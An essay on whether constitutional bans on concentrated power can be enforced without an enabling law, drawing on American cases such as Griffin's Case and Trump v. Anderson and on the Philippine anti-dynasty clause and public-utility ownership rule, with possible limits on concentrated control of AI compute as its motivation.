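# Constitutional Limits on Concentrated Control over AI When No Law Puts Them into Effect

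## When a constitutional ban works without a further law

Some constitutions forbid a person, family or company from gathering too much of a particular kind of power, such as elected office, control of a market or ownership of the press. The bans are often one sentence long, and their drafters left the details to an enabling law, a statute that defines the terms, names an enforcer and sets penalties. The Philippine constitution of 1987, for example, prohibits political dynasties "as may be defined by law". Legislatures do not always pass such a law. The ban then remains in the constitution without a statute defining how much power is too much, and eventually someone asks a court to apply it anyway.

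The same problem arises for artificial intelligence because a few companies and governments control the main inputs. Very few organizations can pay for the compute (the chips and data centers that perform the calculations) needed to train a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. Those organizations also control deployment, meaning who gets to use the trained model and for what. People who worry about such concentrated control, where one person, company or office decides how an important resource is used, may want a constitutional limit that the next legislative majority cannot repeal. But because the technology changes quickly, drafters would be tempted to write a general ban and leave the numbers to a later law, and the ban may wait a long time for that law.

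### A rule that a judge can apply

American lawyers call a constitutional provision self-executing if courts can apply it without a further law. The usual test comes from Thomas Cooley, who sat on Michigan's supreme court from 1864 to 1885 (Larsen 2025, *Judge Joan Larsen Remarks*). His treatise on constitutional limitations, first published in 1868, became the standard reference on the point. He asked whether the text supplies a rule good enough to protect the right or enforce the duty, or whether it "merely indicates principles". A constitution may very clearly require county and town government, he wrote, but if it doesn't set out the range of that government and the machinery to run it, a further law is needed.

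The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this test in *Davis v. Burke* (1900). An Idaho prosecutor had charged Davis with murder by information, a formal accusation filed without a grand jury. Idaho's constitution allowed this once a magistrate had committed the accused for trial. Davis argued that the clause needed a statute to take effect, and that Idaho's 1891 statute was void because the legislature had not followed the proper procedure in passing it. The Court ruled against him chiefly because he had never raised the point in Idaho's courts, but it also held that the clause needed no statute. Lawyers had known for centuries what an information was, so the provision was complete, and "if complete in itself, it executes itself." Justice Brown added that a provision is self-executing only to the extent that it can be executed, which means that one part of a clause may take effect while another part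 still needs a statute.

A constitutional rule that no company may own more than 30 percent of a country's broadcasting licenses would probably pass Cooley's test, since a judge can count licenses. A ban on "excessive control of broadcasting" probably would not, at least as the basis for an order to sell assets, because the judge would have to choose the measure, the ceiling and the remedy. Vagueness alone doesn't explain this, since "equal protection of the laws" is also imprecise and American courts apply it without waiting for Congress. The difference seems to be in what the judge has to do. In an equal protection case, the judge usually compares one government act with the standard and either upholds it or strikes it down, whereas enforcing a vague limit on concentration would require the judge to decide how a market should be structured.

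Courts now look at more than the wording to decide whether a provision works without a further law. American Jurisprudence 2d, a legal encyclopedia, says the signs that it does include a detailed description of the right, a drafting history that shows how the provision was meant to work, and the absence of any directive to the legislature. Ending a ban with "as may be defined by law" counts against it on the last of these.

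### What a ban can do while the legislature is silent

Even without an enabling law, a provision that fails the test may still void a government act, support a claim against a private party, or justify an order requiring the legislature to pass a law. It may also guide how other laws are read and help build political pressure.

Courts enforce a constitutional ban most readily by voiding a government act that violates it. In 1895 South Dakota's House of Representatives asked the judges of the state's Supreme Court whether it had to provide for the census that the state constitution required that year. Their answer, *In re State Census*, distinguished prohibitions from other constitutional provisions because a law that conflicts with a prohibition is void without any action by the legislature. Courts can also act quickly. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down President Truman's April 1952 order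 to seize the country's steel mills less than eight weeks after he issued it, and *Sweeping Section Three Under the Rug* (Baude and Paulsen 2025) cites that speed as a model. A court could likewise use a ban on monopoly to void an exclusive license or the approval of a merger. But it needs a government act to void, and there may never be one if a company grows by buying equipment on the open market.

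A constitutional ban can change what an existing statute means. Chief Justice Salmon Chase stated the general principle in *In re Griffin* (1869) that when a text can be read in two ways, a court should prefer the reading that fits the spirit of the larger document. A judge who follows this principle might read an ordinary competition law more strictly because the constitution disfavors monopoly, without having to decide whether the monopoly clause is self-executing.

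A constitutional order to legislate can be harder for courts to enforce than a ban. The South Dakota judges held that the census clause was mandatory, but that no branch of government had authority to enforce it against the legislature, even through a writ of mandamus, a court order telling a public body to perform a legal duty. If the legislators did nothing, the old apportionment of seats would remain in force. Some other constitutions, including those of Brazil and Kenya, give courts a procedure against legislative omission, a legislature's failure to pass a law that the constitution requires.

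The South Dakota judges thought only political pressure could move a legislature under such a clause, through the legislators' responsibility to their constituents and their sense of public duty. The clause can still help reformers, who can quote it against their opponents. Congress once responded to that kind of argument within two years.

### Who can sue, and whom

One obstacle to a claim against a private party, however clear the ban, is standing, the right to bring a case. A claimant usually has standing only after suffering some specific harm, but the harm from concentrated power tends to be spread across many people. A citizen who fears that one company controls too much may have no injury that every other citizen doesn't share, and American federal courts normally dismiss such cases. State courts can be less strict. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Anderson* (2024) began with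 six Colorado voters who could sue because the state's election code allowed voters to challenge a candidate's eligibility. Spain and much of Latin America have the amparo, a lawsuit to protect a constitutional right directly, though the claimant still has to show that the right is theirs to assert.

The other obstacle is that a constitutional provision may bind only the state. A provision that also binds private people and companies has horizontal effect, and in the United States provisions almost never do. The essay *State Action Doctrine* gives the usual reason, which is that a constitution exists to create and limit a government, and the government can then control private people through ordinary statutes. This division of labor is sensible as long as the legislature passes those statutes.

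How far the rule goes became clear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Civil Rights Cases* (1883). Congress had made it an offense for inns, theaters and railroads to turn people away because of their race. The cases before the Court included a man whom a San Francisco theater had refused a seat in the dress circle and a woman whom a conductor had kept out of the ladies' car. The Court struck down the relevant sections of the act. The Fourteenth Amendment limits what states may do, Justice Bradley wrote, and Congress's power to enforce it extends no further than the prohibition itself. So here an enabling law did exist, and it failed because the ban underneath it did not reach private conduct. (The Court left open whether Congress could have relied on its power over commerce instead.)

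The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, is the exception. According to the official commentary, the Constitution Annotated's *Thirteenth Amendment* (2022), it took effect on ratification without further government action and binds private individuals directly. It works this way because it "names no party or authority", as the Supreme Court put it in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905, reprinted in Open Casebook), and just forbids slavery. Rutherglen (2008), a law professor, counts it as the only constitutional provision still in effect that regulates private action, since Prohibition, the other one, was repealed.

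Litigants tried early on to apply this exception to economic power. In the Slaughter-House Cases of 1873, New Orleans butchers argued that a slaughtering monopoly granted by Louisiana placed them in a kind of servitude. The Court limited the ban to personal servitude and, as vLex's *Thirteenth Amendment (Judicial Interpretation)* recounts, refused to extend it to grants of monopoly. Anyone who wanted to use the US Constitution directly against a dominant company would therefore need new text that covers private parties as plainly as the ban on slavery does.

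### Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment

The best-known American dispute over enforcing a constitutional ban without a statute concerns public office. Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, bars from state and federal office anyone who swore, as a legislator or officer, to support the Constitution and then engaged in insurrection or rebellion. Congress can lift the bar by a two-thirds vote of each house. Section 5 gives Congress power to enforce the whole amendment by "appropriate legislation".

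A prisoner named Caesar Griffin tested Section 3 within months. A jury in Rockbridge County, Virginia, had convicted Griffin, who was Black, of shooting with intent to kill, and Judge Hugh Sheffey had sentenced him to two years. Sheffey had taken the oath as a state legislator in 1849 and had voted in 1862 for measures to sustain the Confederacy. Nobody claimed that the trial was unfair. Griffin's lawyers argued that Section 3 had removed Sheffey from office on the day it took effect, so the sentence was void. On December 7, 1868, the federal district judge, John Underwood, agreed and held that a court could enforce Section 3 without a statute, according to a timeline by Josh Blackman and Seth Barrett Tillman on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

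Chase, hearing the appeal as a circuit judge, reversed. Much of his opinion concerned the consequences of ruling the other way. Former Confederates filled offices across the South, and if they had all lost their authority in July 1868, every judgment, recorded deed and sheriff's sale since then was worthless. Chase also thought that stripping a whole class of people of their offices without trial was inconsistent with the guarantee of due process. Releasing Griffin would not have removed Sheffey from office, as Griffin's lawyers conceded.

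But Chase's lasting argument was about procedure. Before a ban on a class of people can operate, somebody must find out who belongs to the class, and for that, he wrote, "proceedings, evidence, decisions, and enforcement of decisions, more or less formal, are indispensable". He held that only Congress could provide them. This test differs from Cooley's. Everyone admitted that the words of Section 3 covered Sheffey, so the rule was clear enough to apply, but Chase found no procedure for applying it.

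Chase didn't need to go that far. He reported that the justices of the Supreme Court had unanimously agreed that a prisoner cannot win release merely because the sentencing judge had no valid right to his office, and that rule alone would have kept Griffin in custody. The New York Sun called the decision more odious, if possible, than *Dred Scott*, in an editorial reprinted in Balkinization's *Newspaper Commentary on Griffin's Case* (2023). Only months earlier, as the Federal Judicial Center recounts, lawyers for the former Confederate president Jefferson Davis had argued before Chase that Section 3 required the court to drop the treason charge. Chase agreed with them and treated the section as operative without a statute. Balkinization's *Self-Execution and Section Three* (2022) objects that the Griffin opinion never explains the difference between the two positions.

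In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Blackman and Tillman draw a distinction that may help. They say that without a statute, a constitutional clause can work as a shield, meaning a defense against the government, but not as a sword to disqualify someone. Davis plainly used the clause as a shield. Griffin is harder to classify because he, like Davis, only wanted to get out of custody.

In 1869 Senator Lyman Trumbull complained that hundreds of men were holding office in violation of the amendment. The Enforcement Act of 1870 let federal prosecutors sue to remove them and made it a crime for them to stay. It is doubtful that this vindicates Chase. Balkinization (2024) argues from the debates that members saw the act as an additional means of enforcement. It also notes that Congress was granting amnesties in the week before the act passed, which would have been odd if nobody was yet disqualified.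 Congress later repealed the act's removal and criminal provisions.

When Colorado voters sued in September 2023 to keep Donald Trump off the state's presidential primary ballot, they relied on Section 3 of the Fourteenth Amendment, a clear ban with almost no federal law to carry it out. After a five-day trial, the state court found that Trump had engaged in insurrection on January 6, 2021, but held that Section 3 did not cover the presidency. Colorado's supreme court ruled 4–3 that it did, held that no act of Congress was necessary, and ordered Trump's name off the ballot. On March 4, 2024, the day before the primary, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

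Five justices went beyond the result to explain who may enforce Section 3. They began with Chase's point that somebody must determine which individuals the ban covers, and held that the Constitution gives Congress the job of prescribing how. States may disqualify their own officials, but the majority found nothing in the Constitution that gives them this power over candidates for federal office. It thought such a power would be strange in an amendment meant to restrain the states. A state that barred a candidate before the vote would also force Congress to hurry any decision to lift the disability, which in the 1860s it had sometimes done after an election. The majority found only one example of a state enforcing Section 3 against a would-be federal officer, a Georgia governor's refusal in 1868 to commission a winning congressional candidate. It added that Congress can pass only enforcement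 laws proportionate to the conduct that Section 3 forbids, so states acting alone might have had more freedom than Congress. It also warned that a candidate could be eligible in some states and not in others on the same facts, because standards of proof and rules of evidence differ.

Justice Barrett agreed that states cannot enforce Section 3 against presidential candidates and would have decided only that. She wrote that a suit under state law did not require the Court to decide whether federal legislation is the only way to enforce Section 3.

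Justices Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson also accepted the patchwork argument, but they criticized the rest of the majority's reasoning. Their best argument is that the Constitution requires two-thirds of each house to lift a disqualification, yet on the Court's view a simple majority could achieve the same thing by repealing the enforcement law or never passing one. They added that the other guarantees of the Fourteenth Amendment need no legislation, and neither does the two-term limit on presidents, which is itself a ban on concentrated power and is easy to apply because it only requires counting. They called Griffin's Case a nonprecedential opinion by a single justice, and quoted Trumbull's view that the amendment itself disqualifies people while a statute provides a quicker remedy. They also feared that the majority had ruled out even defensive uses, such as when someone prosecuted by an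 insurrectionist officeholder challenges that official's authority.

The majority had a fair answer on patchworks, but the point about ascertainment is weaker than it looks, because a Colorado trial court had just ascertained the facts in five days, with witnesses and evidence. On the reasoning that all nine justices shared, the state lacked authority over a federal election.

Lawyers still disagree about what the case decided. The Congressional Research Service's *Disqualification of a Candidate for the Presidency, Part II* (2024) reports that the Court held that Congress, not the states, is responsible for enforcing Section 3 against federal candidates and officeholders. Baude and Paulsen, who had argued before the ruling that the section disqualifies people immediately, maintain that the Court rejected only one method of enforcement and that Trump remained ineligible after the decision.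 They may be right as a matter of doctrine, but the 1870 provisions were no longer in force, and the surviving statute, a criminal law against insurrection, disqualifies only people convicted under it. Trump won the election that November and took office in January 2025.

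## The Philippine ban on political dynasties

The Philippines adopted its present constitution in 1987, a year after a popular uprising drove out Ferdinand Marcos Sr., who had governed with several relatives in high office. Article II, Section 26 requires the State to guarantee equal access to public service and to "prohibit political dynasties as may be defined by law". The constitution doesn't define a dynasty, so a judge could not tell from the text whether a governor's cousin may run for mayor, whether a daughter may take over her father's seat when his last term ends, or what should happen to a candidate who breaks the rule.

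Jose Nolledo, the clause's main advocate in the commission that drafted the constitution, described a governor who reaches his term limit and has his son run for the post. He argued that a ban would open offices to capable people from poor families. Opposing commissioners thought voters should be free to elect anyone. By leaving the definition of a political dynasty to Congress, the majority could adopt the principle without agreeing on which relatives it covered. Tirol (2025), in *Political dynasties and their Constitutional prohibition*, traces the clause to the drafters' wish to keep political power from concentrating in a few families, and says it lay dormant for decades because Congress passed no law to implement it.

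The last six words of the clause gave Congress the job of drawing the boundary, and courts treated them as a reason to stay out until it had. They also raised a question that went unanswered for 39 years, which is whether Congress could decline to draw any boundary at all. And because the clause instructs the State to prohibit dynasties, a clan that fills every office in a province breaks no rule until a statute forbids it. (Limits on ownership elsewhere in the same constitution state percentages, and courts enforced those directly.)

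### Four decades of bills

Members of Congress have filed anti-dynasty bills since the first legislature elected under the new constitution, but most never left committee. Manuel (2022), *An Act Prohibiting the Establishment of Political Dynasties*, filed by the left-wing representative Raoul Manuel, went to the House suffrage committee in August 2022 and stayed there. Two years later, a senator's broader bill, Padilla (2024), *An Act Defining and Prohibiting Political Dynasties*, proposed to cover relatives up to the fourth civil degree. Philippine law counts these degrees by the steps between two relatives through their common ancestor, so a parent is one step away, a sibling or grandparent two, an aunt or nephew three, and a first cousin four. It counts relatives by marriage, or "affinity", in the same way.

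Until 2026, only one anti-dynasty bill had reached debate on the House floor, in 2014, and the House never voted on it. GMA News' *Anti-dynasty bill sponsored in House plenary for 2nd time* reported that a bill had reached floor debate for the second time in almost 40 years.

The usual explanation for Congress's failure to pass the law is self-interest. Isagani Cruz, a retired Supreme Court justice, conceded in a 2007 column that a dynasty may be hard to define and that Congress could use this as an excuse. He thought the real reason was that members would not commit "political suicide" by applying the ban to themselves. The Kapatiran Party, a small party that later sued over the missing law, has collected similar complaints going back to 1997. This history is an imperfect guide to how a legislature would treat a limit on AI companies, because legislators would face heavy lobbying but few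 would have relatives whose careers the limit would end.

The Supreme Court did not help reformers for most of this period. In *Pamatong v. Commission on Elections* (2004), the election commission had struck a man off the presidential ballot as a nuisance candidate, and he relied on the first half of Section 26 to challenge the decision. The Court held that the promise of equal access creates no right that courts can enforce. *Belgica v. Ochoa* (2013) concerned the second half. Taxpayers challenged a fund that let legislators pick local projects, arguing, among other things, that the money helped dynasties stay in power. The Court struck the fund down on other grounds. It held that Section 26 is not self-executing because of the words "as may be defined by law", and declined to rule on the dynasty argument while no statute defined the policy.

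The remaining option was to force Congress to write the statute. According to the fact-checking organization Vera Files' *Fact check*, the Court rejected a petition to do so in 2013 as well, on the ground that compelling Congress could violate the separation of powers. This left the Philippines in much the same position as South Dakota in 1895, when judges found a duty to legislate that no court could enforce.

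### The youth councils

Congress did once define a forbidden family tie, for officials of youth councils. Every barangay, the smallest unit of Philippine local government, has one of these councils, called the Sangguniang Kabataan, whose officials must be between 18 and 24. Republic Act No. 10742, which reformed the councils, bars anyone from serving on them who is related within the second degree to an incumbent elected national official, or to an elected regional, provincial, city, municipal or barangay official in the same locality. Legislators called this the "Anti-Dynasty clause" when they debated it.

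The Supreme Court of the Philippines' *Merson C. Calubag vs. Commission on Elections and Kimberly P. Joseph* (2026) shows how the rule works in practice. On August 28, 2023, Calubag filed to run for chair of the youth council in Barangay Magtangale. He signed the candidacy form, which required him to swear that he had no disqualifying relative in office, but his mother sat on the barangay council. Joseph petitioned the Commission on Elections (COMELEC) to cancel his candidacy, and attached the mother's oath of office and an official information sheet that named him as her son.

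In a late answer, Calubag said that his mother had resigned on August 25, three days before he filed. He produced a letter with that date. But the barangay logbook recorded her reporting for duty on August 30, and the barangay secretary swore that his mother had asked on September 1 for help drafting a resignation and handed it in on September 6. COMELEC canceled the candidacy. On April 8, 2026, all 14 participating Supreme Court justices agreed to uphold the cancellation.

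COMELEC could easily determine whom the ban covers, the step that worried Chief Justice Chase in *Griffin*. Congress had specified the relatives, the commission had put the rule on a form as a sworn statement, and the election code already provided for canceling a false certificate. A private person could start the case, and the evidence was a logbook and some affidavits. The Court could decide the case without interpreting Section 26.

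Justice Kho, who wrote the decision, nevertheless added a passage about the constitution. He described the youth-council law as Congress's response, at that level, to the call to define dynasties, and observed that no other law gave a workable definition. He then cited figures on how many offices dynasties hold, called the situation "an affront to the Constitution", and ordered that both houses of Congress receive a copy of the decision. In *A stern warning on dodging the political dynasty issue*, Rico Domingo (2026), a lawyer whose group was already suing to compel Congress to act, urged legislators to treat Kho's phrase as more than commentary.

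### How much office the dynasties hold

Kho's figures came from the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ). As of 2024, members of dynasties represented 216 of the country's 253 legislative districts (85 percent) and were mayors of 113 of its 149 cities (76 percent). The decision gave slightly lower shares of 80 and 75 percent. By the center's count, dynasties also hold 71 of the 82 provincial governorships. *HB 8389 is a fake anti-dynasty bill* (2026), by the small socialist party Partido Lakas ng Masa, puts dynasties' share of the Senate at 83 percent, or 20 of 24 members. The senators include four pairs of siblings, which the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *A compromise anti-dynasty bill* (2026) gave as one reason to finally pass a law.

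Under PCIJ's broad definition, a House member is dynastic if any relative holds or has ever held elected office, even a late uncle who once sat on a town council. A law that only barred close relatives from serving at the same time would affect far fewer people. The count also can't distinguish politicians who win because of their family from those who would have won anyway.

Ronald Mendoza and colleagues at the Ateneo School of Government in Manila estimated in 2019 that dynasties' share of governorships had risen from 57 percent in 2004 to 80 percent, and their share of House seats from 48 to 67 percent. Their method differs from PCIJ's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, and some of the apparent rise since 2019 may come from the change of definition. That change doesn't affect the increase between 2004 and 2019. Section 26 was in force throughout those years and, on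 these measures, did not stop dynasties from gaining ground.

### The Supreme Court orders Congress to legislate

Reformers had meanwhile returned to the Supreme Court, where the Kapatiran Party filed the first of a new group of petitions in November 2022. Wilfredo Trinidad and other members of the class of 1976 at the University of the Philippines' law school filed another in 2024. A group of retired officers and other campaigners followed in January 2025, and the 1Sambayan Coalition, an opposition alliance, filed its own that spring. According to the Philippine Daily Inquirer, the retired justice Antonio Carpio represented 1Sambayan, and a former ombudsman, priests and academics joined its petition. The Court consolidated the cases. Besides seeking a declaration, the petitioners asked the Court to give Congress one year to act and to treat a failure to do so as contempt, as Manila Bulletin's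 *SC requires Congress to comment on petition to enact anti-political dynasty law* (2025) reports.

To get around the 2013 ruling, the petitioners relied on a power that American courts lack. Article VIII of the 1987 constitution requires the courts to decide whether any branch of government has committed "grave abuse of discretion". Its drafters added this duty because judges under Marcos had avoided difficult cases by calling them political questions. Earlier decisions had defined grave abuse to include conduct so arbitrary that it amounts to "a virtual refusal to perform a duty". Artemio Panganiban, a former chief justice, explained the petitioners' theory in a *Philippine Daily Inquirer* column headlined "Quixotic chances of anti-dynasty petitions". He wrote that they had to prove that 38 years of inaction met that standard.

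The Court ruled unanimously for the petitioners. *SC directs Congress* (Galvez, 2026) reports that in mid-September 2026 the Court's spokesperson, Camille Ting, announced a writ of mandamus directing the Senate and the House to pass an anti-dynasty law. *高院指示國會：通過反王朝法* (2026), in the Chinese-language Manila daily 菲律宾商报, gives a fuller account. Justice Ramon Paul Hernando, who wrote the decision, reasoned that Section 26 is a command and not just an aspiration, since the word "shall" covers the ban on dynasties as well as the guarantee of equal access. He held that the disputed phrase, "as may be defined by law", lets Congress decide what a dynasty is and how far the prohibition goes, but not whether to prohibit dynasties at all.

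This reading seems right as a matter of language, and it is compatible with *Belgica*. A clause can be too incomplete for a judge to apply to a candidate and still impose a duty on the body meant to complete it. The remedy was harder, since the Court accepted that the separation of powers normally prevents it from ordering Congress to perform a discretionary act. It held that this case was an exception because the abuse of discretion was clear and the injustice manifest. It took judicial notice of the many bills that Congress had let lapse, meaning that it accepted them as established without requiring proof. It also considered research on how common dynasties are and on their social and economic effects, and noted their spread into the party-list system, which reserves a fifth of House seats for parties meant to represent groups such as workers, farmers and ethnic minorities.

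The Court held that existing laws did not satisfy Section 26, although the youth-council law and two codes for the Bangsamoro, an autonomous Muslim region in the south, restrict dynasties to some extent. It reasoned that the ban envisaged in the constitution applies to public service broadly, while these laws cover only narrow parts of it.

The Court left the content of the law to Congress, including the degree of kinship, the offices covered and the penalties. It didn't adopt the one-year limit. The constitution sets no deadline. The Court held that this does not permit endless delay, but it told Congress only to act "with utmost urgency" and "at the earliest opportunity", as quoted in Interaksyon's *Cardinal urges Congress to pass anti-dynasty law after SC ruling* (2026). Press accounts of the decision mention no penalty for disobeying it. An effective one is hard to imagine, since holding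 more than 300 legislators in contempt would itself be a constitutional crisis. Courts in Brazil and Kenya have gone further against legislatures that failed to act.

The Court also held, against the petitioners, that nobody can compel COMELEC to write its own rules for disqualifying members of dynasties, which may matter more than the missing deadline. COMELEC removed Calubag from the ballot and has the forms and procedures to do the same to a candidate for governor, but without a statute it has no definition of a dynasty to enforce. The ruling made Congress's inaction unlawful but did not change who may run for office. If Congress does nothing before the 2028 national elections, every dynasty in the country can field the same candidates as before.

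### House Bill 8389

The House had approved a bill three months before the Court ruled. In late 2025, after a corruption scandal over flood-control projects drew large protests, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., son of the ousted president, asked Congress to give the subject priority. LEDAC's *PBBM asks Congress to prioritize 4 bills*, an official notice, records the request. The House merged 17 proposals into House Bill 8389 and passed it on June 3, 2026 by 267 votes to 20, with seven abstentions. (One broadcaster's report, Fernandez (2026), *House approves Anti-Political Dynasty Bill on final reading*, gives 271 to 16.) House Bill 8389 was the first anti-dynasty bill to pass either chamber. The pending lawsuits and the rebuke in *Calubag* may have helped, but the protests and the President's request came before *Calubag*, so the courts probably deserve only part of the credit.

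The bill defines a political dynasty as the "concentration, consolidation, or dominance" of elected office by a married couple or by relatives up to the second degree, according to Manila Bulletin's *Proposed anti-political dynasty law gets penultimate House nod* (2026). Relatives up to the second degree are parents, children, siblings, grandparents and grandchildren, including half-siblings, relatives born outside marriage, and in-laws at the same distance. The bill would bar such relatives from holding or seeking certain offices at the same time. Candidates would have to make a sworn declaration about their relatives, much as Calubag did.

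The House bill's restriction applies only within one level or unit of government. Rosete (2026) explains in *Why oppose HOR's anti-political dynasty bill?* that the president, vice president and senators form one group, and a person in that group blocks close relatives from the rest of it but not from a governorship or a seat in the House. The same principle applies within each province, city, municipality and barangay, and within each legislative district for House seats.

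| Arrangement | Under House Bill 8389 |
|---|---|
| A president and a sister in the Senate | Barred |
| Two siblings in the Senate | Barred |
| A governor and a spouse as vice governor | Barred |
| A president and a son in the House | Allowed |
| A governor and a daughter as mayor in the same province | Allowed |
| Two brothers in the House from different districts | Allowed |
| A mayor and a first cousin as vice mayor | Allowed |
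| A son who succeeds his father as governor | Allowed |

The last of these is the case Nolledo used in 1986 to explain why the country needed a ban.

The bill would break up all four pairs of siblings in the Senate and keep a president's sister out of that chamber, where Imee Marcos, the current president's sister, has a seat. But the House was lenient with its own members. Critics quoted by the Philippine Daily Inquirer called the rule on House seats absurd because each district has only one representative, so two relatives could never have represented the same one. They concluded that House members are practically exempt. Youth-council candidates would face a stricter rule than members of Congress, since a 19-year-old with a mother in the Senate couldn't run for a village youth council, although her older brother could run for governor.

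NAMFREL, a citizens' group that has observed Philippine elections since the Marcos years, made the most detailed case against the bill. It wants the ban extended from the second degree of kinship to the fourth because, it argues, clans work through uncles, aunts, nephews, nieces and first cousins. It also considers the division by level of government a fatal concession and expects families to reorganize around the rule. This is plausible, because a clan with a governor and a vice governor could comply by moving one of them to a mayor's office or a House seat. Business groups were just as hostile and warned that the measure could strengthen dynasties instead of limiting them (Virata 2026, *Business groups reject anti-dynasty bill*).

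The main sponsors were Speaker Faustino Dy III and Majority Leader Sandro Marcos, the president's son. *Will Philippines’ new bill entrench the political dynasties it aims to curb?* (Beltran, 2026) notes that both come from political clans. Their own earlier bill had covered relatives up to the fourth degree. *Sandro* (Orcullo, 2026) reports that Marcos called the critics' concerns warranted, said he would be "an idiot" to deny belonging to a dynasty himself, and explained that the House would not support a ban beyond the second degree. He added that the new bill was meant to start the conversation and that the Senate would surely write its own version. Deputy Speaker Paolo Ortega similarly defended it as the "most realistic" version, according to *Rep. Ortega calls House anti-dynasty bill ‘most realistic’ version* (Magbanua, 2026).

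The sponsors have a point, since stricter bills had produced nothing since 1987. Even a weak law would create the definition, the sworn form and the enforcement procedure that made the youth-council rule work, and a later Congress could change "second" to "fourth" with a one-line amendment. But the vote count supports Marcos less than he suggested. Orcullo's report mentions a two-thirds requirement, but an ordinary Philippine bill needs only a majority of the members voting. With 294 members taking part, the bill needed 148 votes and got 119 more than that. A stricter version might still have failed, but nobody can tell because the House never held a recorded vote on one. Basilio reports in *Antidynasty bill advances in House on second hearing* that members approved the bill by voice vote at the stage when they could still have proposed changes, which ended the chance to strengthen it by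 amendment.

The Court's ruling in September made the House bill's weaknesses more important, because Congress now has to pass a law and that bill is the furthest along. If it were enacted, Congress could argue that it had obeyed the writ and that any family arrangement outside the statute was lawful by definition. Opponents could cite the Court's rejection of partial laws as insufficient, but the Court rejected those because they covered only a youth council and one region, while House Bill 8389 covers every level of elected office. The bill's gaps concern which relatives count and in what combinations, which the Court expressly left to Congress. Carpio, who had helped win the case, warned in November that dynasties "will become more entrenched" if the bill passes (Ong, 2026, *Dynasties ‘more entrenched’ in House bill*).

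### The Senate and the people's initiative

The House sent its bill to the Senate on June 8, 2026. The Senate had its own proposal, Senate Bill 1901, which also covers relatives only up to the second degree and makes mostly the same distinctions between levels of government. Its main addition is a set of limits on party-list seats. According to Bulatlat, close relatives could not hold party-list seats at the same time, in the same party or different ones. Nor could one relative hold a party-list seat while another held national or local office, or immediately afterward. The Senate bill would therefore restrict succession, but only where a party-list seat is involved. Chel Diokno, a party-list representative who wants stricter rules, backed the bill for that reason (Orcullo 2026, *Diokno*).

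After the Court issued the writ, the presidential palace said it agreed with the Court and repeated that the bill was a priority, as Romero (2026) reported in *Palace backs SC stance on political dynasty bill*. The Catholic bishops asked for a "genuine and effective" law. But the Senate bill was still pending when the Court ruled, and in mid-November Carpio was still speaking of the House bill as a proposal. Two months after the Court ordered action with the utmost urgency, the country still had no anti-dynasty law for its national and local offices.

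Some campaigners want to bypass Congress through a people's initiative called "Dapat Isa Lang", roughly "It should be only one". The constitution lets voters propose a law if at least 10 percent of registered voters sign a petition, including at least 3 percent of those in every legislative district. If COMELEC finds the signatures sufficient, it holds a referendum, and the proposal becomes law if a majority of the votes cast favor it. The initiative would let voters define a dynasty instead of leaving the definition to the people the ban is meant to restrict.

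The constitutional power of initiative also depended on an enabling law. Congress passed one in 1989, and it works for ordinary statutes. When campaigners tried to use the initiative in the 1990s to lift term limits by amending the constitution, the Supreme Court held in *Santiago v. Commission on Elections* (1997) that the amendment clause was not self-executing and that the 1989 law did not adequately cover amendments. A petition for an anti-dynasty statute avoids this obstacle, but a petition to add a definition of political dynasties to Section 26 would face it.

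Collecting the signatures is the larger difficulty. Ten percent of the electorate is about seven million people, and Filipinos have never enacted a national law this way. The 3 percent rule also requires campaigners to collect enough signatures in every district, including the 216 that PCIJ counted as having dynastic representatives. Many voters there depend on the local dynasty for jobs, medical help or burial money and may hesitate to sign. In the week after the ruling, the columnist Jarius Bondoc (2026) predicted in *Expect Congress to defy SC, thwart anti-dynasty initiative* that legislators would disobey the Court and also obstruct the petition.

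## Philippine limits on ownership that courts enforced directly

The Philippine constitution leaves Congress to define political dynasties, but it sets an exact ownership requirement for public utilities. Article XII, Section 11 lets the government grant a franchise (a license to run a utility) only to Filipino citizens or to companies "at least sixty per centum of whose capital is owned by such citizens". The rule dates from the 1935 constitution, whose drafters wanted to keep foreigners from controlling services vital to the economy and national security.

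A judge can apply a percentage, and the clause avoids the problem of horizontal effect because it restricts what the government may grant. A telephone company must meet the condition to keep its franchise. But the word "capital" in the clause was unclear, and a large company's legal position depended on its meaning.

### The meaning of "capital"

The Philippine Long Distance Telephone Company (PLDT), the country's largest telecommunications company, had two main kinds of shares. Holders of common shares elected the directors and collected nearly all the dividends, while holders of preferred shares had no vote. Filipinos owned almost all the preferred shares, largely because a 1973 decree by Ferdinand Marcos Sr. had required applicants for a PLDT line to buy them. In 2011 foreigners held 64 percent of the common shares but less than 14 percent of all shares combined. PLDT was therefore well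 within the limit if "capital" meant all shares, but far over it if the word meant only voting shares.

Wilson Gamboa, a shareholder, sued in February 2007 over the government's sale of an indirect stake in PLDT to an affiliate of First Pacific. First Pacific, a Hong Kong investment firm, was already one of PLDT's largest owners. The sale closed the day he filed. The Supreme Court took up only the legal question of what "capital" means. It declined to consider stopping a sale that had already happened or to decide facts about PLDT's ownership.

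The Court sided with Gamboa in June 2011 by 10 votes to 3. Justice Antonio Carpio, who represented petitioners in the dynasty case after he retired, wrote the majority opinion. His opinion in *Gamboa vs. Teves* (2011) defines capital as shares that can vote for directors. He gave the example of a company with 100 common shares, all owned by foreigners, and a million nonvoting preferred shares, all owned by Filipinos. If capital included nonvoting shares, this company would count as more than 99.9 percent Filipino, yet foreigners would choose every director.

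The drafting history is less clear than that example. The 1986 commission had deleted the words "voting stock or controlling interest" from its draft. One commissioner, Adolfo Azcuna, objected that foreigners could then control a company with a minority of its capital. Another replied that the drafters had dropped "stock" only because some associations don't have any, and that for stock corporations they assumed a controlling interest. PLDT's side had argued in an earlier case that the text doesn't distinguish between classes of shares and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the corporate regulator, had always counted both classes. When companies complained that the Court had redefined a settled term, the Supreme Court of the Philippines answered in its 2012 resolution in *Gamboa vs Teves* that no Philippine court had interpreted the term in more than 75 years. Three successive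 constitutions had therefore set a precise percentage without an authoritative interpretation of what it applied to.

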